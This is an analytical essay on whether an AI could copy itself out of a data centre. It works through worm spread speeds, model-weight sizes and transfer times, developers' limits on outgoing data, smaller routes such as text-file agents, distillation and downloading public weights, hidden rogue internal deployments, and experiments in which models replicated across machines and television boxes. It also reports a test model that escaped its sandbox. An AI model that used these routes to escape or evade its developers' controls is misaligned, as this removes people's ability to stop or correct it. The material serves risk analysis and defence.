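Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anybody's help, show how much a prepared program can do in very little time. The fastest on record is Slammer, also called Sapphire, which began to spread on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic records in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90 percent of the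 machines it could infect. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. Slammer contained no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about as much as sixty words of English, and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. It needed no reply from the receiving machine, and a limit on round trips does not constrain such a program. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for replies, and the number of infected machines doubled only about every 37 minutes. Slammer's spread slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was filling the networks.

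Five seconds is short even for the Slammer worm, whose infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes an average of 1.5 after five seconds and about 130 after a minute. But once a second machine was infected, disconnecting the first would not have stopped the worm.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had predicted something similar the year before in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). They described a "Warhol worm", named after Andy Warhol's line about fifteen minutes of fame, which would infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to perhaps an hour. They expected a "flash worm" to take tens of seconds, because its author would list vulnerable machines in advance and the worm would not have to search for them.

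In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) simulated a flash version of the Slammer worm, using more than 182 million measurements of delays on the real internet. The simulated worm reached 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds, about twice a person's simplest reaction time. The time rose to 1.3 seconds when the worm had to set up a connection with each machine first. The average one-way delay in their data was 103 milliseconds, so the faster version took about as long as five one-way trips.

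This was a simulation, and nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild when it was published. But it used measured delays and the observed speeds of real worms, and its results make it hard to believe that five seconds is too short for anything serious to happen.

### Eighty-four packages in six minutes

A more recent case shows that a fast attack can take a lot of preparation. Programmers build much of their software from free packages, which their tools download automatically from public libraries such as npm. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes components for websites. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists all 84 as published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

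The publishing itself took less than six minutes. TanStack's own account, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem* (2026), shows two bursts, with about half of the versions appearing at 19:20:39 and the rest at 19:26:14. Each burst came from an automated process that a maintainer had started by approving a routine change, and the gap between the bursts reflects the pace of that process.

The attackers had started 26 hours earlier. By 11:29 on the day itself they had everything in place, but they then had to wait almost eight hours until a maintainer approved an unrelated change. Faster thinking could have shortened the preparation but not this wait, which took up about 30 percent of the 26 hours. By Amdahl's law, the maximum overall speed-up was therefore about 3.4 times.

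The malicious packages contained a worm, which spread further when programmers installed them. It reached more than 160 packages within hours and compromised two OpenAI employees' devices (VentureBeat, 2026). Outside researchers noticed the first batch within about twenty minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026), but the worm kept spreading.

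A similar worm, ChainDrop, followed in August. A day after it began, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that it had compromised more than 430 packages. The two billion in the title is the number of times programmers' tools normally install those packages in a month, and the number of infected computers is certainly far smaller.

### What a copy of a model would lack

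Slammer was tiny and used a flaw its authors already knew about. Its targets all ran the same database software, and it needed nothing special from the machines it reached. An AI system trying to copy itself would have some of these advantages and lack others.

Size is the most obvious difference. The estimate of one to five seconds assumes a hundred-gigabyte model, which is about 270 million times the size of Slammer. The program in the TanStack packages, at about 2.3 megabytes, was six thousand times Slammer's size, but an ordinary home connection can carry it in about a second.

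Known flaws are probably easier for an AI to come by than new ones. In July 2002, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the Slammer worm later used, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it when the worm appeared six months later. A model can learn about published flaws from its training text, and a capable model may find new ones.

Identical targets matter because one prepared message works on all of them. The flash worm simulation assumed a million machines with the same flaw. Far fewer machines can run a large model, and they differ more from one another. But having fewer targets does not by itself prevent a worm from spreading quickly. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm able to infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour.

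The last difference is that Slammer started running the moment it arrived, on whatever hardware was there, whereas a copied model needs accelerator chips to run.

The worms are good evidence that a prepared program can take control of many machines in seconds, but very weak evidence that a large model could copy itself in that time. Staniford and colleagues noted that an effective worm fits easily in a few tens of kilobytes and could fetch additional functions later. Similarly, an AI might use its five seconds to install a small program that downloads a model over the following days, although people would then have days to find the program.

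### Preparing for systems not yet seen

A plan made in isolation is limited by what the planner knows about the systems outside, which was the forum sceptic's point about unknown software. The attackers in the TanStack case did not have this problem because they were online throughout, could study the project before they acted, and had a day to adjust.

A small mistake can ruin a plan, as it did with the first version of the Code Red worm, which appeared on 13 July 2001. Because of a bug, every copy tried the same sequence of addresses, so extra copies added almost nothing and the worm never infected many machines. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July and infected more than 359,000. Whoever fixed the bug had six days and could see that the first attempt had failed. A system with a single five-second connection would have had no chance to make such a correction.

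Slammer had bugs too. Moore and colleagues found two errors in the arithmetic that chose its targets, which left any one copy unable to reach large parts of the internet. It still succeeded because different copies started from different points and together covered the gaps, without anyone having to understand the errors. So a plan does not need to be correct in every detail if it includes enough varied attempts.

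Knowledge of particular machines also goes out of date. Staniford and colleagues acknowledged that a list of vulnerable machines will probably be somewhat wrong by the time anyone uses it, and that some wrong entries can cut off many machines that come after them. Their earlier paper reports that when Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, its rate of spread implied that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime. A model's knowledge from training is usually months old. General facts, such as which database programs are common, stay accurate much longer than a list of addresses, and Slammer needed only general facts.

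Defenders of the argument can add that an isolated system rarely lacks information about the outside. A model trained on a large part of the public internet will have been trained on the manuals for most common software, and the computer it works on probably has some of that software installed, so it could practise there. It could also prepare for several possibilities, although their number grows quickly. Ten uncertain facts about the outside, each with two possible answers, give 1,024 combinations. Many would call for the same response, and a fast thinker could work through the rest, but it could not prepare for facts it had not thought of.

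Current agents rely heavily on trial and error. Zheng and colleagues found that in 85 percent of one model's tasks and 97 percent of the other's, the agent ran the same test at least three times in a row. One agent did so 56 times. When they gave an agent the same task three times, it took between 222 and 402 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions. Both models were small, and the best models of late 2026 presumably need fewer attempts, but the tasks were ordinary software repairs, with all the files available from the start.

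A second connection would help a great deal. A system with five seconds online on Monday could collect information, revise its plan overnight, and act during another five seconds on Tuesday. Thinking speed would matter again, because the system would have new facts and a whole night to think about them. An agent that stays online for hours has an easier time still, since it can correct a mistake as soon as the other computer responds.

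## What has to be copied and how long the transfer takes

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fit in one packet. A large language model can be billions of times larger. If the model has to send its own weights over the connection, that may well take longer than everything else it does online. In the escape inequality, this transfer time is S/B, the size of the files divided by the connection's transfer rate.

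### File size and transfer time

Developers give the size of a model as its number of parameters, which for this purpose is another word for weights. The files contain little else, so two short formulas cover the whole calculation:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

transfer time = file size / bandwidth

Bandwidth is the rate at which a connection carries data. Network companies quote it in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB, a thousand gigabytes), or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second (Gbit/s), a fast home connection, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. It takes 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. Finishing in five seconds would require 1.6 terabits a second, the full capacity of sixteen 100-gigabit links.

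The table shows the same calculation for some open-weight models, assuming one byte per parameter. The released files may be half or twice that size, depending on how many bits they use per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Gbit/s | Rate needed for five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.6 GB | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 1 Gbit/s |
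| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 3 min 36 s | 22 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 43 Gbit/s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 GB | 4 min 8 s | 25 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 50 Gbit/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 120 billion | 120 GB | 16 minutes | 1 min 36 s | 9.6 seconds | 192 Gbit/s |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 2 h 13 min | 13 min 20 s | 1 min 20 s | 1,600 Gbit/s |

Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish exact sizes. The American research organisation RAND wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of leading models already reached terabytes and would grow substantially. Two years later, Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte model weights" in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A model with ten trillion parameters, the size for which Cerebras is designing its newest system, would take 22 hours to copy at 1 Gbit/s.

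In five seconds, a 1 Gbit/s connection carries 625 megabytes, just enough for the smallest model in the table.

### Compressing the weights

Developers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each parameter to one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits, or to one of 16 values, which takes 4. In a typical scheme, a small group of parameters shares one scale. If the parameters in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, 16 values in steps of 0.1 cover the range. A parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and no parameter changes by more than 0.05.

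Each error is small, but there are billions of them and they accumulate from layer to layer. At 8 bits, a model usually loses so little quality that few users would notice. At 4 bits it loses more, though many people accept the loss to run a model at home. Below 4 bits, quality drops quickly unless the developer trained the model for such low precision from the start. Lossless compression, the kind used in zip files, avoids this but saves much less space, because most digits in trained weights look nearly random.

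A 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4.5 GB. Transferring it takes 36 seconds at 1 Gbit/s and less than four seconds at 10 Gbit/s, so a small model could be copied within a five-second window over a good business connection. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits is 500 GB, which takes 67 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Even at one bit per parameter, it would take nearly 17 minutes at that speed.

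Compression also takes time, because a program has to read the entire original and round every number in it. A developer may already have compressed the model to make inference cheaper, in which case the smaller files are ready to copy.

### The route out of a data centre

The one-to-five-second estimate is based on the fast links between chips that share a model, often in the same room. Connections to the outside world don't need to be nearly as fast, because the model's output is text.

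The text that AI models write takes up little data compared with their weights. One guess is that 200,000 copies of GPT-5 run at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. A token is about four or five bytes of text, so together they would produce roughly 45 megabytes a second, or less than 0.4 Gbit/s. At that rate, they would take about six hours to write a terabyte, the size of the weights. Real services also send other data, sometimes including images or sound, but weights leaving a building would still add a lot to the normal traffic.

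The files have to leave a storage system, cross the internal network, the connection to the internet and the receiver's line, and then be written to the receiver's disks. The transfer runs at the speed of the slowest stage. If a data centre can send at 100 Gbit/s and the receiving machine is on a 1 Gbit/s line, the rate is 1 Gbit/s. An ordinary hard disk writes about 200 megabytes a second, so it would take a thousand of them to record a terabyte in five seconds.

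Copying the 100-gigabyte model assumed in the one-to-five-second estimate would take more than 13 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s external connection, about 100 times as long as over the slowest cluster link.

### Whether a model can reach its own weights

The model needs access to the files before any transfer can start. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a language model cannot see its own weights under normal conditions, so it can't duplicate them the way an ordinary program can duplicate its own file. The weights determine how the model responds to its input but are not part of that input, so a model asked to print its weights could only make up numbers.

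An agent that can run commands can copy any file that its machine allows it to open. If someone runs an open-weight model and its agent on the same computer, those files may include the model's weights. Commercial services usually keep the model separate from the agent. As RAND notes, most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that resists copying.

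During a test at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview escaped the closed environment it was working in, reached the open internet and emailed the researcher in charge, as a simulated user had told it to. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, by dadaam, reports that, by Anthropic's own account, this environment was separate from the system that held the weights. So the model had the network connection that the old argument requires, but the connection did not give it access to its weights.

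People asked the same question after an incident at OpenAI in 2026. One commenter in the online discussion *But have the weights left the server* knew of no disclosure or other reason to think that OpenAI's weights had got out by any means. This doesn't rule out a leak, because a company might not know about one or might not disclose it.

### Leike's case for watching this one ability

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued in a post that self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes much of the post.

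Leike says developers control a model if they can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. A model under control may still do harm, but its developers can limit the harm by stopping the model once they notice. Leike's rule of thumb is to ask whether the model is running on the developer's own servers. If it is running on somebody else's, the developer may legally own it but still depend on an administrator who doesn't respond. Leike also thinks exfiltration is probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though people rather than the model did the copying.

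Leike therefore ranks a model's ability to escape above its ability to survive and spread on outside computers, which matters only after it has escaped. Surviving and spreading should also be easier, since far more people can run software on a rented server than could get the weights out of an AI company. A model could escape without knowing how many parameters it has or how to train a new model, so the important test is whether it could overcome its developer's actual security, including by persuading or deceiving employees. If it could, safety depends on whether it would choose to, and the developer has to show that it wouldn't.

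Leike's argument doesn't depend on speed, since he considers a model that needed a month to get its weights out as dangerous as one that needed five seconds. He also notes that good security makes escapes rarer, but a model that escapes anyway must be more capable and can do more harm. However, an escaped model would fall behind over time, because it would struggle to train a better successor without a great many chips while its former developer keeps improving its own models. Leike imagines that it might find an economic niche, possibly a criminal one, that pays for its computing.

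Anthropic was less worried about one particular model, Claude Mythos Preview. In its April 2026 assessment, it judged that even a successful escape was less likely to lead to major or irreversible harm than most of the other dangers it considered, such as sabotage of safety research. It added that the benefit of catching the model trying to escape arguably outweighs the damage if the model succeeds. Anthropic thought that continuing to operate independently without being detected was near or beyond the limits of this model's abilities, so its judgement may not hold for a more capable one. Leike was writing about models in general, including much more capable ones.

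### Limits on outgoing traffic

The size of a model's weights makes them easier to guard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards, which it adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. The limits slow the transfer and make a large one look unusual, so that security systems can block it. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that nobody could get the weights out before an alarm went off, even after breaking into much of the company's network.

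Anthropic doesn't publish its limits on connection speed, but the effect of any limit can be calculated. A terabyte takes 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 Gbit/s, 22 hours at a tenth of that rate, nine days at a hundredth and three months at a thousandth. A model that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person saves just under eight hours on a plan that would take the person eight hours. A cap on the connection can add far more time than that, and it works without anyone having to react.

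More than a hundred other controls accompany the traffic limits. One gives employees only temporary access to the weights, and only after they use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. In its longer report, Anthropic calls the traffic limits preliminary and experimental. It also says it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network. That would be hard to combine with selling access to a model, since customers expect to reach it online at any time.

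OpenAI has published less detail. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists controls on outgoing traffic among the company's basic defences, along with access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and adopted a "deny-by-default" policy, which keeps internal systems off the internet unless somebody permits a connection.

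Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well all this would work, because the companies are describing their own defences. In the Mythos assessment, Anthropic expected that any single attempt to take the weights would be "somewhat unlikely to succeed", but it considered its security measures only a weak reason for confidence. It relied more on the lack of any sign that the model would try to leave, and on the limited harm it could do outside. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the next such assessment, Anthropic listed ten main controls but withheld its caveats about six of them from the public version. It also expected theft to become more tempting as other ways of gaining access to a model's abilities close.

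RAND's study provides an outside standard for judging a company's security. It describes 38 distinct kinds of attack and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. At level one a company can keep out amateurs, at level three it can withstand organised criminals or insiders, and at level five it can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading companies were finishing level two and moving into level three. Anthropic says its present measures cannot stop state attackers who use entirely new methods. An AI as capable as the one in the classic argument might belong in that class. Against such an attacker, the calculated time to copy a model over a capped connection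 is more reassuring than Anthropic's description of its security measures.

### Sending something smaller

A system could continue elsewhere in several ways without sending its own weights. Each quickly sends something different through a narrow connection.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can have the receiving machine download the weights. The agent then has to send only a web address and a short set of instructions, perhaps a few hundred bytes, before the connection closes. The download is no faster, and Kimi K2.6 still takes over two hours at 1 Gbit/s. The new copy has all the original's abilities but lacks whatever the agent has learned since it started work, unless the agent also sends its notes. Several hundred pages of notes come to about a megabyte, which takes less than a hundredth of a second to send at 1 Gbit/s.

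A closed model can't do this, because no public site has its weights. It could start a public model with a set of instructions, but that would be a different model with its own abilities and habits, and it might not follow the instructions.

An agent can also copy just the part of itself that is text. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became extremely popular in early 2026, stores what makes one agent different from another in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. These hold the agent's name, personality and standing instructions. The rest of the software is free to download, and the thinking is done by a model that the agent reaches over the internet, usually through a company that charges by the token. To copy itself, the agent has to put the files on another server, install the framework there and start it. At 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of the speed of a fast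 home connection, sending 50 kilobytes takes 0.04 seconds. With a long history and a to-do list, the files might reach a megabyte, which takes 0.8 seconds. A terabyte of model weights would take nine days.

Nothing on this list gets an agent out faster, and the copy is as capable as the original for as long as it can use the same model. But it depends on someone to pay for every token and on the company that runs the model, which can see its requests and refuse them. By Leike's rule of thumb, a closed model that works this way has never left its developer's servers. If the agent was working inside that developer's systems when someone cut it off, its copy depends on the company it was trying to escape. The copy could switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, but then a different model would be reading the notes. The expected harm from such agents is closer to that of computer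 viruses, with scams, spam and stolen computing time, than to the extinction in Urban's story. These agents need much less ability than a model that steals its own weights, so they are likely to appear sooner.

### Teaching a new model

Someone without access to a model's weights can still train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills such as coding and hacking.

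If transcripts average 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts come to about 450 megabytes, which takes less than four seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s. Generating those 100 million tokens at 54 tokens a second would take three weeks in a single conversation, or half an hour in a thousand parallel conversations. Somebody then has to train a model on the transcripts, starting from one that is already good, because 100 million tokens are far too few to teach a new model language from scratch.

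The student also learns only from the text it sees. Anthropic shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and it has begun to paraphrase some of the text its models write between actions. To test the protection, Anthropic trained models on real transcripts with and without it. The protection clearly reduced what the students gained in coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

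Hintze tested the more extreme case, in which a model teaches a successor that starts with random weights. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest language models in general use. The parent generated text, and the child trained on it to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token. After training on two billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of standard tests. For example, on a test where guessing scores 25 percent and the parent scores 55 percent, such a child would score about 35 percent.

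Sampling and training took about two days on one H200, a data-centre chip, and cost $100 to $200 in rental. The parent's weight file, at 16 bits, is 1.2 gigabytes and would cross a 1 Gbit/s line in less than ten seconds. Teaching therefore took some 18,000 times as long as copying the file and gave a much worse result. The two billion tokens of text also take up around nine gigabytes, more than seven times the size of the weights. The parent has to keep running next to the child to supply its estimates, so the method can't work once the connection has closed.

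More training would help, but Hintze could not tell how much. One curve fitted to the results levels off at about 41 percent of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits equally well. The child agreed with its parent most on the kind of text the parent tends to generate unprompted, and less on text further from that. It also kept more of the facts on which the parent's confidence was highest. A child of that child would presumably lose more.

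### Models that write the code for their offspring

The same paper also describes a smaller copy, which fits into less than two kilobytes. Hintze wanted to know whether a language model could reproduce as living things do, by passing on a description for building the offspring. In the first version, someone prompts the model with a set phrase, and it writes out a string of 1,791 characters. An outside program runs this string as code, which creates a new, untrained network of 1.2 million parameters and trains it only on the string itself. The trained network can then write out the same string, and the cycle begins again.

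Hintze followed this for three generations and took 20 samples of the string from each. In each generation, 14 or 15 of the 20 were exact copies. The rest contained mistakes, and nearly any mistake in a program this short stops it from working.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original string while working as Hintze's coding assistant. Hintze then asked other AI models to write one, given only a description of the outside program. Five of nine leading models succeeded. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B also succeeded, out of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally did. Those were compressed to 4 bits, but most were also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression hurt their performance.

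A string of this length would cross a 1 Gbit/s line in 14 millionths of a second, and it is small enough to go almost anywhere. But it preserves almost none of the parent's abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 can run a research project, while the network that its string produces can only write out that string. In a later version, Hintze added 100 facts, and the network learned to answer questions about them. After 300 steps of copying, with no selection for keeping the facts right, 26 of the facts had picked up errors, and the network could answer 84 of the questions.

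Hintze concludes that no current model can combine the two methods. The smallest model that wrote a working string has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model small enough to copy by teaching, and even that copying was slow and lossy. For a large model, copying the weight file is still the most efficient way to reproduce and the only exact one. Hintze expects current models to be easy to detect if they spread in secret because they are so large, at least until hardware and algorithms improve.

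### Whether the copy is still the same AI

In the old argument, an AI copies "itself", which was a simple idea when writers imagined a mind or a single program. A present-day agent has at least two parts that can be copied separately: the weights, which hold its abilities and habits of thought, and the notes, which hold its memory and plans. A copy with both is the same AI for all practical purposes.

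A copy of the weights alone is an intermediate case. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, imagines a model that gets its own weights published, so that strangers download and run them. These copies would not remember escaping, but they would tend to think like the original, and might have time to reflect while doing paid coding work. Goedecke thinks it fair to call this escaping, even if the copies never coordinate or share a goal. That seems right if the danger lies in the model's general dispositions. But if it lies in one particular plan, each copy would have to come up with the plan again, and its new circumstances may give it no reason to.

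If only the text files are copied, the plan survives, but a different model may read it. This could still be dangerous, though how dangerous depends on the model. A student model has some of its teacher's skills but none of its memories, unless the training text includes them. Hintze's smallest offspring inherit neither skills nor memories.

For Leike's purposes, what the copy is called matters less than who can switch it off. By that standard, the copy that downloads a public model is the most troublesome of the small ones, since it keeps its full abilities and needs no company's permission to run. It also adds the least to what already exists. RAND left public models out of its study because there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of them. The files of Kimi K2.6 were beyond recall once its developer published them and strangers began to download them, without any AI having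 escaped. An agent that starts another copy adds a running process with its own instructions, which requires finding a computer with enough memory and the right chips.

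## Where a copy could run

Copied weight files do nothing until a computer loads them into memory and runs text through them. Any large disk can hold the files, but few computers have the memory and chips to run a big model. The fourth premise of the escape argument is that suitable hardware exists outside the developer's control and that the system can gain access to it.

### Memory and chips

The weights have to come out of memory again for each token, so in a model that uses all of them every time, the memory sets a ceiling on speed:

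tokens per second ≤ bytes the memory delivers per second / size of the weights in bytes

Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read from it at roughly 3,000 gigabytes a second. A model with 27 billion parameters, at one byte each, fits on one such chip, which can read all 27 gigabytes about 110 times a second. At one full read per token, the model would write about 110 tokens a second, 33 times as fast as a person talks.

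The maximum speed is much lower on a desktop computer. Ordinary memory might deliver 80 gigabytes a second, which allows about three tokens a second, slightly slower than speech. If the weights don't fit in memory and the computer must read them from a hard disk at 200 megabytes a second, each token takes two and a quarter minutes, so the model would still run but be too slow for much practical use.

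A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An operator would probably use 16, because the text of each conversation also takes up memory and servers commonly hold eight chips each. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts the minimum to seven chips, which fit in a single server. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This makes them faster, but they still need memory for all their weights, because the next token may use different ones.

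The chips also have to be close together for the model to write quickly. If thirteen machines on different continents each held a thirteenth of the layers, and each one-way trip between them took 50 milliseconds, a token would need 650 milliseconds to get round. The model would then write at most one and a half tokens a second, less than half the speed of speech, however fast the chips were. The machines could work on many conversations at once, but each conversation would be slow.

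Loading the weights also takes time, which is the L in the escape inequality. A fast solid-state disk reads perhaps 5 gigabytes a second, so 27 gigabytes takes over five seconds and a terabyte more than three minutes. Even if the files of a 27-billion-parameter model were already on the receiving machine, they would not finish loading within a five-second window, so the copy would run only if something on that machine started it afterwards.

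### Renting chips

Many people who need these chips rent them by the hour. The H200 in Hintze's teaching experiment, a chip with more memory than the H100, cost $50 to $100 a day to rent. The table applies that price to larger models. It includes a row for five trillion parameters because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives that as a rough minimum size for some leading models.

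| Model | Weights at one byte per parameter | 80 GB chips needed | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 GB | 1 | $50–100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 GB | 2 | $100–200 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 TB | 13 | $650–1,300 |
| Five trillion parameters | 5 TB | 63 | $3,150–6,300 |
| Ten trillion parameters | 10 TB | 125 | $6,250–12,500 |

A copy that rents its hardware has to earn or steal the rent. A million dollars would keep between 330 and 670 copies of Qwen3.6 27B running for a month, but only 26 to 51 copies of Kimi K2.6. If each copy earns twice its rent, it can pay for a second one and the population can double, but if each earns less than its rent, the copies stop when the money runs out. Earning money therefore matters as much as copying files. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, treats obtaining resources and replicating onto new machines as separate abilities.

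Companies that rent out servers require an account and a way to pay, and they may check a customer's identity. An AI would have to meet those requirements or find a person to rent for it. Either would normally take far longer than five seconds, and a system that was offline until the connection opened could not have arranged it beforehand. An agent that has spent weeks online could do so much more easily, especially if its work includes spending an employer's money on servers. The rental company could still end the arrangement by closing the account, but it would first have to identify the account.

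*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes future systems that might acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. This description draws on 2024 work by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The paper adds that some such systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

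### Using machines without permission

An AI that breaks into other people's computers doesn't have to rent its own. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a test by the group Palisade Research in which the open-weight model Qwen3.6 27B spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful hop took about 50 minutes, 600 times as long as a five-second window. At 1 Gbit/s, sending the files would take less than four of those minutes.

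Each machine on that route had to be able to run a 27-billion-parameter model. Slammer needed only a common database program, and far fewer computers have a powerful accelerator and can also be broken into. People who buy expensive chips also tend to keep them in use, so a model that took one over would slow down somebody's paid work.

### Staying inside the developer's data centre

A system can also run extra copies inside the developer's own data centre. The weights are already loaded onto suitable chips there, so an agent that starts more agents has no files to transfer, almost no loading time and no rent to pay, and the copies run at full speed.

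METR investigated this possibility in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they use those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing.

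According to *Landmark new METR report*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the finding shows that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments successfully. This is a stronger claim than METR's "plausibly". Starting a minimal deployment is also easier than keeping one going while the developer is looking for it.

A small rogue deployment could be hard to spot by its chip use alone. On servers running 200,000 copies of a model, the guess quoted earlier for GPT-5, another hundred would add 0.05% to the load. By Leike's rule of thumb, these agents would still be under control, because the developer owns the machines and can switch them off. But if they could work unnoticed for a week, about 120,000 times as long as five seconds, they could use that time to look for money, accounts or a route to the weights.

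### A model on fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a self-copying AI could do without data-centre chips, which they regard as an obvious target. It might instead use smart ovens, television boxes and other cheap devices, which are plentiful and often badly secured.

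One test ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 off-brand Android television boxes. The boxes had 4 gigabytes of memory each and cost about $55 apiece, or around $825 in total. The model has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. It was too big for any single box, so each box held some of the layers and passed its results to the next. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second.

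*AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a separate experiment on installation, in which the researchers divided replication into four stages: the AI has to find another device, gain control of it, get a model running on it, and then spread from there. The third stage is harder than it may look, because unfamiliar devices need different software, the versions have to match, and each machine produces its own errors.

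Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, managed this stage on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a Jetson Nano, a small hobbyist board, to a Mac and a high-end gaming card. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), an article by the security company Red Code, reports that it installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than itself. Installing its own weights would probably be about as difficult, since the two models are nearly the same size, but the experiment did not test this.

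The eight-out-of-nine figure also overstates the model's reliability, since its first attempts succeeded about 45 percent of the time. When the researchers let each new instance inherit the previous one's code and short notes, the success rate rose to between 61 and 84 percent over six generations. Notes like these take up almost no space, so a spreading population could easily pass them on, and later copies could be better at spreading than the first. Letting the model consult the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference. 爱范儿 reports that the small model often failed to identify what to ask.

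The last experiment combined the stages. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices, isolated them behind a firewall and started an agent on one. They told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

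### How large and how fast such a population could be

Nobody has watched a population of these copies grow, so the researchers estimated how fast it would grow from two measurements, the amount of computing an installation needed and the speed of a real television box. 爱范儿 gives 28 to 51 hours per installation for Qwen3.5-9B, and Red Code gives 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model.

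Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a doubling time of days. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, so even the 28-hour doubling time is nearly 12,000 times as long. The estimate depends on how much the model has to write. A copy should need less time if it has better notes, or if it meets the same type of device again and can repeat its earlier installation.

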